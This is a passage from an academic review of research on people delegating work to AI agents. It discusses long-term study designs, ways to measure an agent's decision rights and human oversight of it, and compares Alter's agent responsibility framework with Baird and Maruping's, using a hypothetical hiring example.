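With this change, the framework's appraisal would cover preferences as well as endowments, and the software's preferences would be treated as uncertain estimates instead of known attributes. Park's tests of how far prompts can shift a model's recommendations are a first step toward measuring these preferences.

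### Effects over months

Most experiments in this field last an hour or less. Svensson and Keller cite research by Liu and colleagues (2022) on how appraisals of past outcomes affect willingness to delegate, which covers one cycle of the feedback loop. Over months, delegation may also change the delegator's skill, and therefore the endowments she brings to the next comparison. The Journal of Management Information Systems call for papers especially welcomes studies of such long-term effects on people.

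A company could avoid the selection problem in Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users by introducing an agent in stages. With 12 returns departments, it could give the agent to a randomly chosen four in January, another four in April and the rest in July. Every month, all the staff would decide 20 claims without it. If skill fell in each group after it received the agent but stayed level in the groups still waiting, delegation would be the likely cause. The company would have to keep testing people who stopped delegating or changed jobs, or it would reintroduce the selection problem.

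Longer studies would also show whether the parties' roles are stable. The Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems call for papers asks researchers to treat agency as something that emerges in practice rather than fixed beforehand. A person may begin a project as the delegator and end it carrying out the agent's plan. Studies that assign the roles at the start, as the experiment on seeing and stopping does, would never reveal this change.

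### Measuring delegation without asking about intentions

Theories of use rely heavily on what people intend to do, and much research on delegation has followed them. The Journal of Management Information Systems call for papers welcomes trace data, the records that software keeps of what people and programs did. But counts of messages to an assistant, or of characters it wrote, measure activity and are weak evidence of who had the right to decide.

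A better record would list each permission an agent holds, its limits, when it began and when it was withdrawn. From this, a researcher could calculate the share of all decisions that the agent had the right to make and the share in which its decision took effect unchanged. If a refund agent may settle 160 of 200 daily claims and staff change eight of its decisions, these shares are 80% and 76%.

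These measures still miss real authority, because they show no delegation when a manager rubber-stamps every proposal. Researchers can detect this by planting mistakes among the agent's proposals, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and counting how many of the mistakes people catch. They could then study unintended delegation, which a survey of intentions can't detect.

### Alter's rival account

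In the *agent responsibility framework* of Steven Alter, an information systems researcher, the delegator is instead a whole work system, and the proxy is any fully automated program, even a single decision rule. An analyst places each of the program's jobs in a grid. One side lists six roles: monitoring work, providing information, providing capabilities, controlling activities, sharing in them, and carrying them out. The other lists facets of work, such as making decisions and communicating. Using six facets gives 36 combinations, and using Alter's full list of 18 gives 108.

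He illustrates it with an imaginary company that uses two programs to hire staff. One advertises jobs and communicates with applicants, and the other ranks them. Hiring now takes less time and effort, but applicants find the communication program mechanical, and the company has hired three unsuitable people in six months.

A researcher using Baird and Maruping's framework would probably start with a hiring manager and the ranking program. The program has no formal right to hire anyone, but the manager may have appraised it too highly and stopped reading applications from people it ranked low. If so, showing her how often applicants it ranked highly turned out to be bad hires should lead her to overrule it more often and with better judgment.

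Alter's grid also draws attention to the communication program. Good applicants may give up when they meet a mechanical interface, leaving a weaker group to rank. Even a perfect ranking and an attentive manager wouldn't solve the problem then, and a study of only that dyad would miss the cause.

The company could test both explanations at once. A recruiter would write personally to applicants for a random half of the vacancies. Separately, a random half of the managers would see the ranking program's past record. Three bad hires in six months are too few to compare, so the company would first look at how many strong applicants withdrew and how often managers overruled the ranking.

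Alter's framework is better for finding where in an organisation to look, but weaker at explaining why a manager trusts a program, what she does after it fails, and how a program hands work to her. It counts a single decision rule as an agent, so its grid doesn't separate software with discretion from software that follows a fixed instruction. Alter supports the framework with examples but reports no empirical test, so the objection about refutation applies to it as much as to Baird and Maruping's. A researcher could still combine the two frameworks by using Alter's grid to decide which person and program to study, then deriving a delegation model for that pair.
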